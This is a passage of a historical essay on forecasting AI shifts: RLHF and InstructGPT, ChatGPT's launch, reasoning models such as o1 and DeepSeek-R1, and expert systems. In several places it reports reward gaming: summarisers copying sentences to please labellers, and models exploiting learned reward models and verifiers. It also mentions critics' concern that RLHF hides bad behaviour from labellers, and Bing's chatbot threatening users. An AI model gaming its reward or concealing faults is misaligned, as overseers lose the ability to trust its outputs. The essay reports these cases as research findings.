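Paul Christiano, who led much of this work at OpenAI, had been writing about the approach since 2015. He recalls that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. Others had already trained programs on people's ratings, but on much simpler tasks.

Christiano and his co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, showed workers pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. On simulated robot tasks, a program trained on 700 of these comparisons did nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program beat ordinary training at the racing game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert.

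Christiano and colleagues also tried tasks that had no built-in score. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. For an Atari game, they estimated the labour at about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing at about $25, which was a good answer to the objection about cost, at least for games.

The experiments also showed how the method could fail. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, one program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

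Christiano was the person best placed to forecast the progress of training on human feedback, and he was right about its direction but expected it much too early. He planned to have a version for language models by the middle of 2018, and later said the schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. An early prototype, built on a recurrent network before the transformer came out, had not looked promising enough to continue.

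In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues reported language results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a cheerful or a vivid style. After the model was trained on only 5,000 human choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise text using 60,000 human choices. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the posts. The researchers had told the labellers to penalise mistakes but had not mentioned copying, and labellers could check a copied sentence quickly. Labellers even slightly preferred a program that copied the first three sentences of every text. Ziegler and colleagues concluded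 that the labellers had judged something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

For the 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with the labellers, until labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Summary length accounted for some of the advantage of training on feedback, about a third in a 6.7-billion-parameter model.

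That paper also contains a forecast of sorts. More than two years before ChatGPT, it listed dialogue first among the tasks to which the method could apply, followed by translation, question answering, speech and music. The direction was right, but the paper gave no date and did not suggest that dialogue would matter more than music.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied RLHF to whatever people typed into OpenAI's service for developers. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for part of a set of some 13,000 prompts used in the first stage of training. They also ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs for the reward model. The researchers called the resulting models InstructGPT.

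Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By the scaling law that OpenAI had published in 2020, a plain language model of the smaller size should have a loss (its error in predicting text) about 45% higher than one of GPT-3's size. Someone who tracked only the loss would therefore have ranked GPT-3 first, even though labellers found it less useful.

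Reinforcement learning on the largest model also took little computing power, less than 2% of what had gone into training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues argued that, at least for their customers, more work of this kind was a better investment than training larger models.

Standard benchmarks showed little of this. RLHF lowered the model's scores on several of them, including tests of reading comprehension and translation, and mixing ordinary pretraining back in only partly reversed the drop. Benchmarks favoured tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

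But the customers' prompts gave little sign of ChatGPT either, since labellers classed only 8.4% of them as chat. InstructGPT also still made simple mistakes, such as accepting the false premise of a question and offering several theories about why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

### What OpenAI expected in November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free web page where anyone could talk to a GPT-3.5 model trained with RLHF. According to a passage from The Atlantic reproduced in Willison (2023), some employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced that it had reached a million users within five days.

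The betting pool is the best evidence of what insiders expected, because they gave numbers beforehand. Even the highest guess was too low by a factor of at least ten. The story of the pool comes from one employee. Other recollections agree with it, although people may understate their earlier expectations after a huge success.

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder whose team built ChatGPT, told UC Berkeley's Kara Manke in 2023 that nobody at the company had been very excited about it. GPT-4 had already finished training, and ChatGPT looked weak beside it. Liam Fedus, who also worked on ChatGPT, gave a similar account to MIT Technology Review's Will Douglas Heaven for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023). "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," he said.

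Others were worried about the launch. The Verge's history of it, reposted by Techyes (2024), describes a team that saw chatbots as a backwater of machine learning with no successful precedent. They discussed making a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for keeping it general. Some wanted to wait for GPT-4. Sam Altman went ahead, partly in the hope of beating a competitor to market, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. Unlike most of his staff, he seems to have thought a chatbot was worth racing to release.

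Familiarity with GPT-4 can't be the whole reason for the low expectations, because outsiders had also tried ChatGPT. Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and relatives of the staff tested it, and that they liked it but none of them raved. He later thought ChatGPT succeeded partly because people showed one another what they had used it for, and if he was right, so small a test could not have revealed that effect.

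### Six assistants, one success

By the end of 2022 several companies had built something comparable.

| System | Company | Training on human judgements | Who could use it in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | Fine-tuning on people's ratings, without reinforcement learning | People on a waiting list, in limited demonstrations |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | Fine-tuning on human conversations, without reinforcement learning | The American public, from August |
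| Sparrow | DeepMind | RLHF, with a list of rules for the assistant | Participants in research |
| Galactica | Meta | None; Meta trained it mainly on scientific texts | The public, for three days in November |
| Early version of Claude | Anthropic | RLHF | Staff and selected testers |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | RLHF | The public, from 30 November |

ChatGPT was the only one of the six that combined RLHF with open public access. Public access alone did not make a system successful. Meta also opened its systems to the public, but BlenderBot 3 soon became known for odd and offensive remarks. Galactica produced false research, and Meta took it offline about two weeks before ChatGPT came out.

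RLHF alone does not explain the attention ChatGPT got either. Anthropic and DeepMind had also used it to train assistants, but had not released them. OpenAI offered developers another RLHF model, text-davinci-003, at about the same time as ChatGPT, and it drew much less attention. Christiano thought text-davinci-003 was only modestly better than the previous version, which had learned from good examples without reinforcement learning.

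Google's and OpenAI's assistants also had different purposes. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, TwinMind's summary of Schulman's 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes Google's chatbots as built around personas and meant for fun. OpenAI wanted an assistant that could also do jobs such as tidying code.

In January 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told journalists that ChatGPT was "nothing revolutionary" and rested on techniques that had been around for years (Fortune, 2023). He was right about the techniques, as the papers from 2017 onwards show. But Meta had released two systems to the public in the preceding months, and neither drew a similar response.

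ChatGPT's success most likely required a combination of a strong underlying model, training that made it helpful and fairly inoffensive, a web page anyone could use, and a company willing to take the risk. This fits Schulman's view that ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps just reliable enough to pass some threshold. The six cases differ in too many ways to show how much each ingredient contributed, but they suggest that specialists were surprised because every ingredient was already familiar to them and none seemed newsworthy.

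### The money that followed

Microsoft was betting on scale when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, before anyone had published a language assistant trained with RLHF. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Fortune reported that Microsoft would invest another $10 billion. At the start of February, UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, and within days Google and Microsoft both announced their own chatbots.

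ChatGPT was probably not the only reason for the tenfold difference, since GPT-4 already existed and OpenAI also had a successful coding model and an image generator to show investors. Still, as with AlexNet and DNNresearch, the large payment came after the public result. An outsider who waited for investors to show that assistants were important would have learned this from the news at about the same time.

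### Did the safety researchers help?

RLHF is an unusual case of foresight because many of the people who expected it to matter were also developing it. They wanted AI systems to do what people intend, and they ended up helping to make a very popular product. People have disputed ever since whether that was good for safety.

Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, defended the work in January 2023. He had always thought simple RLHF would run into trouble once AI systems did things people could not properly evaluate. But he argued that researchers could hardly work on that problem before they had a basic version running. Many of the more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. A working system also gives researchers real failures to study, like the copied summaries of 2019, rather than only arguments about what might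 fail.

He thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it was worth money to them. His "wild" guess was that his work from 2017 to 2020 on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

He conceded that most of the follow-up methods he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well with models of GPT-3's size. He had expected them to start working with models roughly a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on something else.

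Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many safety researchers write, thought the damage was much greater. He believed earlier chatbots had failed as products mainly because they said embarrassing things, and that RLHF gave companies the control they needed. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, since Anthropic, the only other company he knew of with such a system, consisted largely of people from OpenAI. DeepMind also built one, Sparrow, but Geoffrey Irving, who had led the language work at OpenAI, helped to build it, so it hardly weakens Habryka's point.

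Habryka said he had been warning for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. If he remembered correctly, he had foreseen the consequence that OpenAI's own staff missed. But he was recalling private conversations after the event, and said he might have some details wrong.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had drawn an extra $10 billion into AI, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and had brought artificial general intelligence closer by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano accepted that the extra money might be 2% to 5% of the total, but estimated that releasing ChatGPT had an effect of one to four weeks. Nobody can check these guesses, but they are closer together than the tone of the argument suggests, since both come to less than four months.

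Much of the dispute is about whether OpenAI could have made ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning a model on good conversations. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar. The InstructGPT experiments are some evidence against this. About 73% of the time, labellers preferred the full InstructGPT to a model of the same size that had learned only from written answers. But that model was trained on fairly few examples, and more or better ones might have narrowed the gap. The 2020 summarisation study had not settled this either, because the researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of human writing for comparison.

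In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some of its users, which Habryka saw as another test. One commentator had guessed that Microsoft trained the chatbot without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign of what supervised training alone would produce. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, and that companies had made better-behaved models without RLHF.

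Critics also worried that RLHF hides problems, because it teaches a model to avoid whatever looks bad to labellers, and some bad behaviour looks fine to them. The 2019 copying model is a harmless example of how much labellers' approval can differ from what researchers want. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models trained without RLHF, and that if companies had not had RLHF, they would have used cruder fixes to hide the same faults.

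In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that a great deal of alignment work, not only RLHF, speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities because there is market demand for controllable AI. In his view, the main danger is the power that very advanced AI would give to whoever uses it, and making systems obedient does nothing to reduce that power. If he is right, safety researchers should be wary of problems that companies have a commercial reason to solve, and spend more of their time on those that nobody will pay to fix.

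## Reasoning models in 2024

In the fifth shift, developers trained language models to work through a problem at length before answering. ChatGPT had answered a hard mathematics problem about as quickly as an easy one. A transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it writes, so a model that replied at once did very little computation on a difficult question. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training one. By then, researchers had spent years measuring how much extra computation before a move or an answer improved results, first in games and then in language models.

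### Training on answers a computer can check

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In one school problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model must work out how many each person gets. Without a chain of thought, it has to produce "6" straight away. With one, it can first write that 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, then that 8 × 12 = 96, and then that 96 / 16 = 6. Each line becomes part of the model's input, so it only has to take one small step at a time. Writing 1,000 tokens instead of 10 also takes about 100 times as much calculation. Researchers call the computing power used while a model answers inference-time compute, or test-time compute.

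Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use this extra room well. In RLHF, the reward comes from a network that imitates people's preferences, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer directly. OpenAI described its method only in outline, while *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the details for an experimental model called R1-Zero.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 separate answers, each with its reasoning in one marked section and its final answer in another. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on a set of tests. Each answer earned one reward for being correct and another for keeping to the format. Nothing scored the reasoning. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

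A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. Suppose four answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes everything in the correct answers more likely, including any checks and restarts, and everything in the wrong ones less likely. As in RLHF, a penalty limits how far the model drifts from a reference version, which DeepSeek updated every 400 steps.

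If all 16 answers are wrong, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will get at least one of 16 attempts right about 81% of the time. For a model that solves it one time in a thousand, the chance is under 2%. The method therefore needs a model that is already fairly good. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, said in the 2025 Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that he thought trying this on GPT-2 would have achieved almost nothing.

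DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit its flaws during long training, much as OpenAI's summarising models had. But it acknowledged that reliable automatic checks are hard to build for tasks such as writing. Noam Brown thinks people exaggerate this limit. He says Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes reports, works very well even though no program can easily mark a report.

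### The results for o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) tested o1 on the AIME, a 15-problem qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. DeepSeek used the same exam.

| Model | How it answered | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model | One attempt | 12% |
| o1 | One attempt | 74% |
| o1 | Most common answer of 64 | 83% |
| o1 | Best of 1,000, chosen by a learned scoring function | 93% |
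| R1-Zero, before reinforcement learning | One attempt | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero, after reinforcement learning | One attempt | 77.9% |
| R1-Zero, after reinforcement learning | Most common answer of 16 | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One attempt | 79.8% |

OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, noted that OpenAI's two charts used a logarithmic scale for computing power and that the plotted results lay roughly on a straight line. Each doubling of computing power therefore raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The gain from thinking longer was at least as large as that from training longer.

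o1 also did better in simulated programming contests, where it beat 89% of human competitors, compared with 11% for GPT-4o. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 77% with one attempt per question, while GPT-4o scored 51%. A version of o1 trained further in programming ranked in the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with the usual 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have passed the threshold for a gold medal.

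People did not prefer the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o for some writing tasks, and ARC Prize found that o1 scored only modestly on its benchmark of abstract visual puzzles.

DeepSeek's experiment showed that the main part of the method was fairly simple. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers, which grew longer without any instruction to write more. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. To make R1's output easier to read, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of readable examples and later rewarded it for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered its performance.

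DeepSeek released the R1 models for anyone to download, so other researchers could study and build on them. DeepSeek did not have o1's training method to copy, and OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons. But the replication was not completely independent. DeepSeek found that the web pages it used for pretraining included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the base model may have learned from them.

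By late 2026, reasoning models could work on one problem for far longer. In *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a Stanford lecture, Noam Brown said that o1 had worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes and OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model for hours, while systems built around the newest models ran for days or weeks. The models could also solve problems much harder than exam questions. OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. In *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with other specialists. He also mentioned OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another well-known conjecture.

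### Search in games, 2015 to 2021

Noam Brown's interest in the subject came from poker. As a student at Carnegie Mellon University, he helped build Claudico, a program that played 80,000 hands against four top professionals in 2015 and lost clearly. Research groups had been competing to build larger poker models, which did most of their computation in advance. Brown and his supervisor let the next program plan more during a hand, and in 2017 it beat top players. He later estimated that letting a program plan before acting improved it as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger.

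The Go program AlphaGo Zero gave similar evidence the same year. It reached superhuman strength only when it could search through possible moves during a game. A reader in 2017 could have learned from these programs that more thinking time might improve a program far more than greater size. But both games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and each program used a form of search designed for its game. Neither result showed how to search through the possible replies to an ordinary question.

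Four years later, Jones (2021), an independent researcher in London, measured the trade-off between training and thinking time in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. For every tenfold increase in computing power during training, a player could use about 15 times less during the game and still play equally well. A program trained with less computing power could also compensate by searching more during the game.

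Andy Jones was surprised, because he had thought computing power was much cheaper during play than during training. On reflection, he suggested that training has to improve a network's play in every position, while a search during a game only has to find a good move in one. This reasoning applies equally well to language models. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws for those models, had suggested the measurement to Jones. In October 2022, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* fitted a formula to some of the same Hex data and accurately extrapolated how play would improve with more search.

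A reader of Jones's paper in 2021 could have concluded that a second scaling law existed alongside Kaplan's. Training took about 500 hours on gaming graphics cards, and test matches took another 100. But the experiment covered only one board game, Hex, and Jones wondered whether some of his results were specific to it.

### Checking, writing and practising, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI had evidence from language models by October 2021. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected 8,500 school mathematics problems and trained a second network, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. The language model wrote 100 solutions for each problem, and the verifier picked the best. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger, which is roughly the difference in size between their 6-billion-parameter model and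 the full GPT-3.

Cobbe and colleagues also estimated, by rough extrapolation, that a model without a verifier would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. That was a strong reason to expect developers to look for ways to improve models other than making them larger. In another test, a model that wrote out its steps solved 20.6% of the problems, while one that gave only the final answer solved 5.2%. Performance began to fall when the verifier checked more than 400 solutions per problem, probably because the model was then more likely to produce a wrong solution that the verifier scored highly.

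Three months later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Google showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that models could use written steps without any special training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt of a 540-billion-parameter model, which set a record on the same school problems, beating GPT-3 paired with a verifier. The ability appeared only in sufficiently large models. Anyone with access to a large model could have tried this in 2022, which made it the easiest of the precursors to check. But prompting only drew on reasoning the model could already do, and did not show how to improve that reasoning.

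In March 2022, *STaR* (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training method that addressed that problem and came closest to the later recipe. As *Generative Reward Models* (2024) explains, the model writes reasoning for questions whose answers are known, developers discard every attempt that ended in a wrong answer, and the model trains on the rest. They then repeat the process with the improved model. Nobody has to write example reasoning by hand. *STaR* contained most of R1-Zero's method almost three years earlier: a chain of thought, an automatic check and training on what worked. However, *STaR* used only successful attempts, while R1-Zero also learned from its failures and trained on a much larger scale.

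Other work from 2022 gave a reason for caution. Noam Brown's lecture describes Minerva, a Google model whose score on a harder mathematics test rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when it generated many answers to each problem and took the most common one. The score stopped rising before the model reached 100 answers per problem. Generating more answers of the same kind was clearly not enough to produce years of progress.

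On 28 July 2023, the research group Epoch AI published *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos, 2023), which drew these results together. It compared several techniques and estimated that each could typically cut training compute by a factor of ten in exchange for increasing inference compute by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Combining them could cut training compute by a factor of 100 or more. The trade looked best where checking answers automatically took little compute, as with programs and formal proofs, and reasoning models later improved fastest in these areas. The analysis also suggested that companies could probably already run more capable versions of their models than they offered to the public, but at a higher cost.

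The estimate has held up reasonably well. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared later models on the GPQA science questions. One group of models needed about 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,000, roughly 14 times as many, to match a model with ten times its training compute. Epoch's analysis, which appeared more than a year before o1, was the best document for an outsider who wanted to know what was coming.

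### The last papers before o1

Two more studies appeared in August 2024. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a Google model on competition mathematics problems. When the model could already solve a problem some of the time, giving it more computing power to revise its answer or search for a better one could let it beat a model 14 times larger. On the hardest problems, this helped very little, and a larger model was a better use of computing power.

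Snell and colleagues expected developers to use less compute for pretraining and more for inference in the longer term. They were right about the rise in inference, but they published their forecast only a month before o1, which left little time to act on it. They also noted that earlier studies had largely reported negative results, for example when asking models to find and correct their own mistakes. Their own model needed special training to do this well.

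*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) compared several ways of using the extra compute. It left the tree search used in Go programs out of one comparison because that method gave so little accuracy for the compute it required. People who expected language models to follow the example of Go were therefore right that more thinking time would help, but the example gave them reason to expect the wrong kind of search. R1 explores alternatives within one long chain of thought, whose length is not fixed in advance.

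### Kokotajlo's scenario

*What 2026 looks like*, an imagined year-by-year history of AI, was the most striking forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it in August 2021 while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. For 2024, he wrote that some systems would produce a stream of "notes-to-self", but that the notes would wander off and end in gibberish. Even with further training, "this doesn't work nearly as well as hoped". For 2025, he wrote: "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore." Developers would instead be "making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before giving their answers". He used "bureaucracy" to mean a group of model calls that pass work to one another.

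He got the direction right and was off by only a few months on the date, since o1 made notes-to-self work well in September 2024. He was wrong about the mechanism, because he expected developers to combine language models with game-playing programs and train them on the strategy game Diplomacy. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he called this part "totally wrong", because companies had trained their models on mathematics, programming and web research. He said he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be at each stage, and thought he had been lucky with the exact years.

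It is hard to say how much of Kokotajlo's success was luck. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists several misses, including a wave of AI propaganda that failed to appear. Alexander worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario, so he is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so his forecast can't be given a Brier score, and he said he fully expected events to diverge from his story quickly. He also challenged critics to produce an equally detailed scenario from 2021 that had done better. That is a fair challenge, but one famous success is weak evidence about scenario writing in general unless someone also collects the failures.

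### Forecasts from people close to OpenAI

In late 2021, Noam Brown told Ilya Sutskever that AGI was a long way off because language models lacked a general way of reasoning, and finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought it might not be so hard. Brown did not know that OpenAI was already working on one. He told this story in 2025, after Sutskever had turned out to be right, but he has no obvious reason to make up a story in which he was wrong.

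A public statement from February 2023 is better evidence. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), an interview recorded while he was still at Meta, Brown pointed out that developers were scaling up training while the computation used for each answer stayed fixed. He called using extra computation at inference time a big open question and said that "if you can do that, you can get huge, huge gains". He added that the field still lacked a method that worked in general, not only in one game. He gave no date, but he was right about the direction and the reason, and he then moved to OpenAI to work on the problem.

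LifeArchitect's *o1* (2024) also quotes a forecast Brown made on the day o1 came out, that "we aim for future versions to think for hours, days, even weeks". He asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug, better batteries or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Within two years, the time models spent thinking had grown as he said it would.

Outsiders got a hint of o1 in November 2023, when Reuters and other outlets reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*. According to the reports, its system could solve some school-level mathematics problems, which had made some staff very optimistic. The timing fits Brown's later account of becoming convinced, in October or November 2023, that the company had found its new paradigm. The reports were therefore a real signal, about ten months before o1's release. But they gave few technical details, and language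 models had already been solving school problems for two years, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI had found something new or had only improved slightly on a familiar test.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a clearer argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He compared what chatbots did to a few minutes of human thought, and argued that models able to work on a problem for the equivalent of weeks or months would be far more capable. He expected that models could learn the missing skills, such as planning and correcting errors. He was right about the direction and much of the mechanism, three months before o1 was released. However, Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until that spring, so his essay may partly reflect what insiders already believed, which makes it weaker evidence that an outsider could have seen the shift coming.

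### Reports of a slowdown

In November 2024, two months after the release of o1, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and some of its competitors were getting smaller improvements than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. Many readers took this to mean that AI progress was slowing.

The reports may well have been right about pretraining. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raised the possibility that pretraining had reached its limit at about GPT-4's scale, or would continue more slowly. But the reports' wider conclusion was wrong. OpenAI had already published a model that raised the AIME score from 12% to 74%, and DeepSeek's results followed in January. Noam Brown's TEDAI talk was titled "AI Won't Plateau — If We Give it Time to Think".

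The limits of pretraining also help explain why OpenAI worked on reasoning. Brown recalled that many researchers there worried about running out of text to train on and saw reinforcement learning as a way to learn more from limited data. Using inference-time compute was not their main goal. So some of the people building reasoning models had picked the right method partly for a different reason, much as DARPA had with deep learning in 2009.

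### Where the money went before September 2024

Companies spent heavily on inference before o1, but mostly to serve many users at a low price. Inference made up about 60% of Google's computing for machine learning in sample weeks from 2019 to 2021, according to the company. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter version, that was about ten times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommended. The extra training cost more, but it made each answer cheaper because a smaller model could perform as well as a larger one. Meta invested on the assumption that people would want a great many short answers.

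OpenAI made the clearest bet on longer thinking, but outsiders couldn't see it. Brown said the company invested heavily once it had convincing early results in 2023. Some employees objected because the computing power had to come from other projects. One researcher, who thought OpenAI was overrating the idea, left for a competitor before o1 was released. The researcher changed their mind only when colleagues at the new company were alarmed by o1 and redirected their research.

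Charitable money from the Survival and Flourishing fund paid for at least one of the precursors, Jones's work on Hex. Policymakers wrote rules assuming that training would remain the main expense. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* notes that the EU AI Act applies extra requirements to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that a US executive order, since rescinded, used a threshold of 10²⁶. Neither threshold counts the computing power a model uses to answer.

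Investment in running models for long tasks became easy to see only later. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity available to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity.

### Compared with the earlier shifts

The early signs of reasoning models look unusually clear, and not just because they are the easiest to remember. Ignoring everything people said after 12 September 2024 removes Brown's recollections and most of the praise for Kokotajlo. It still leaves two measurements of the trade-off between training and thinking, a training method very similar to R1-Zero's, a public statement that a general solution would bring huge gains, and a scenario with roughly the right year. Nothing comparable exists for the transformer, and OpenAI's staff failed to foresee ChatGPT's success even in the week they released it.

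The approach was also familiar to specialists in the neighbouring field of formal theorem proving, which uses computers to prove theorems. In Zulip Chat Archive's discussion *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024), Jason Rute commented within minutes of the first post that OpenAI's method was "very reminiscent" of what already worked in that field. According to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, many leading laboratories had wanted to combine language models with AlphaGo-style learning.

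Two things should still lower the estimate. Far more people wrote publicly about AI between 2021 and 2024 than before AlexNet, so somebody was more likely to be right by chance. The list of precursors also leaves out ideas that seemed just as promising in 2023, such as asking a model to criticise its own answers or searching over steps of reasoning with the kind of tree search used in Go programs. Someone choosing among these methods would have found many discouraging results, including for approaches that resembled the one that worked.

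Researchers predicted the effects of larger language models more precisely than those of reasoning models. Kaplan's formula let OpenAI estimate GPT-3's loss before training it, but no published formula did the same for o1's exam scores. Of the five shifts, the move to reasoning models probably has the strongest public record of experts foreseeing its general direction. Its timing was much harder to predict. In mid-2023, Epoch's analysis gave readers good reason to expect large gains in mathematics and programming, but little indication of whether they were one year away or ten. Less than two years earlier, Noam Brown, who knew the subject as well as anyone, had guessed that they were far off.

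## Shifts that were expected and did not come

Each of the five shifts had precursors that look clear in hindsight. Several methods that never took over the field also had precursors, along with eminent supporters and sometimes very large budgets. Some of these methods were unsuited to the task, some came decades before the hardware they needed, and some succeeded in a different field. Whether a forecast counts as wrong often depends on its deadline, and most forecasters never set one.

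### Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation

An expert system applies rules that programmers write down after questioning a specialist. One rule might add a certain cabinet and cable to any order for a certain disk drive. A program called R1 used rules like this to configure orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes an estimate that R1 was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

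In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers for this kind of work. The project's research institute, ICOT, chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. If the programmer states that Ann is Bob's mother, that Bob is Cara's father and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can infer that Ann is Cara's grandmother.

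In a 1983 book about the project, Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck predicted that "knowledge engineering", the craft of building such systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s. They also predicted that America would be in deep trouble without a similar effort of its own.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, visited ICOT and reviewed the book. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (JMC, 1983), he had little doubt that the engineers could build parallel machines for logic programming, but he was skeptical that they could make computers reason intelligently about knowledge within ten years. He asked who at ICOT was working on common sense, his own subject, and was told that nobody was. He wrote that common sense required discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance".

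McCarthy was right on both points. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, reported that the machines reached about the planned speed, 150 million logical inferences a second. But the applications never got beyond demonstrations, and the Japanese computer manufacturers lost interest. Feigenbaum and Shrobe also blamed the exclusive use of Prolog, a programming language outside the mainstream. The project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million), according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. In June 1992 the government offered to give the software away. A New York Times report from that week, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, quotes the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, as saying that critics had once called the plan reckless and now complained that it had not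 achieved its grand goals.

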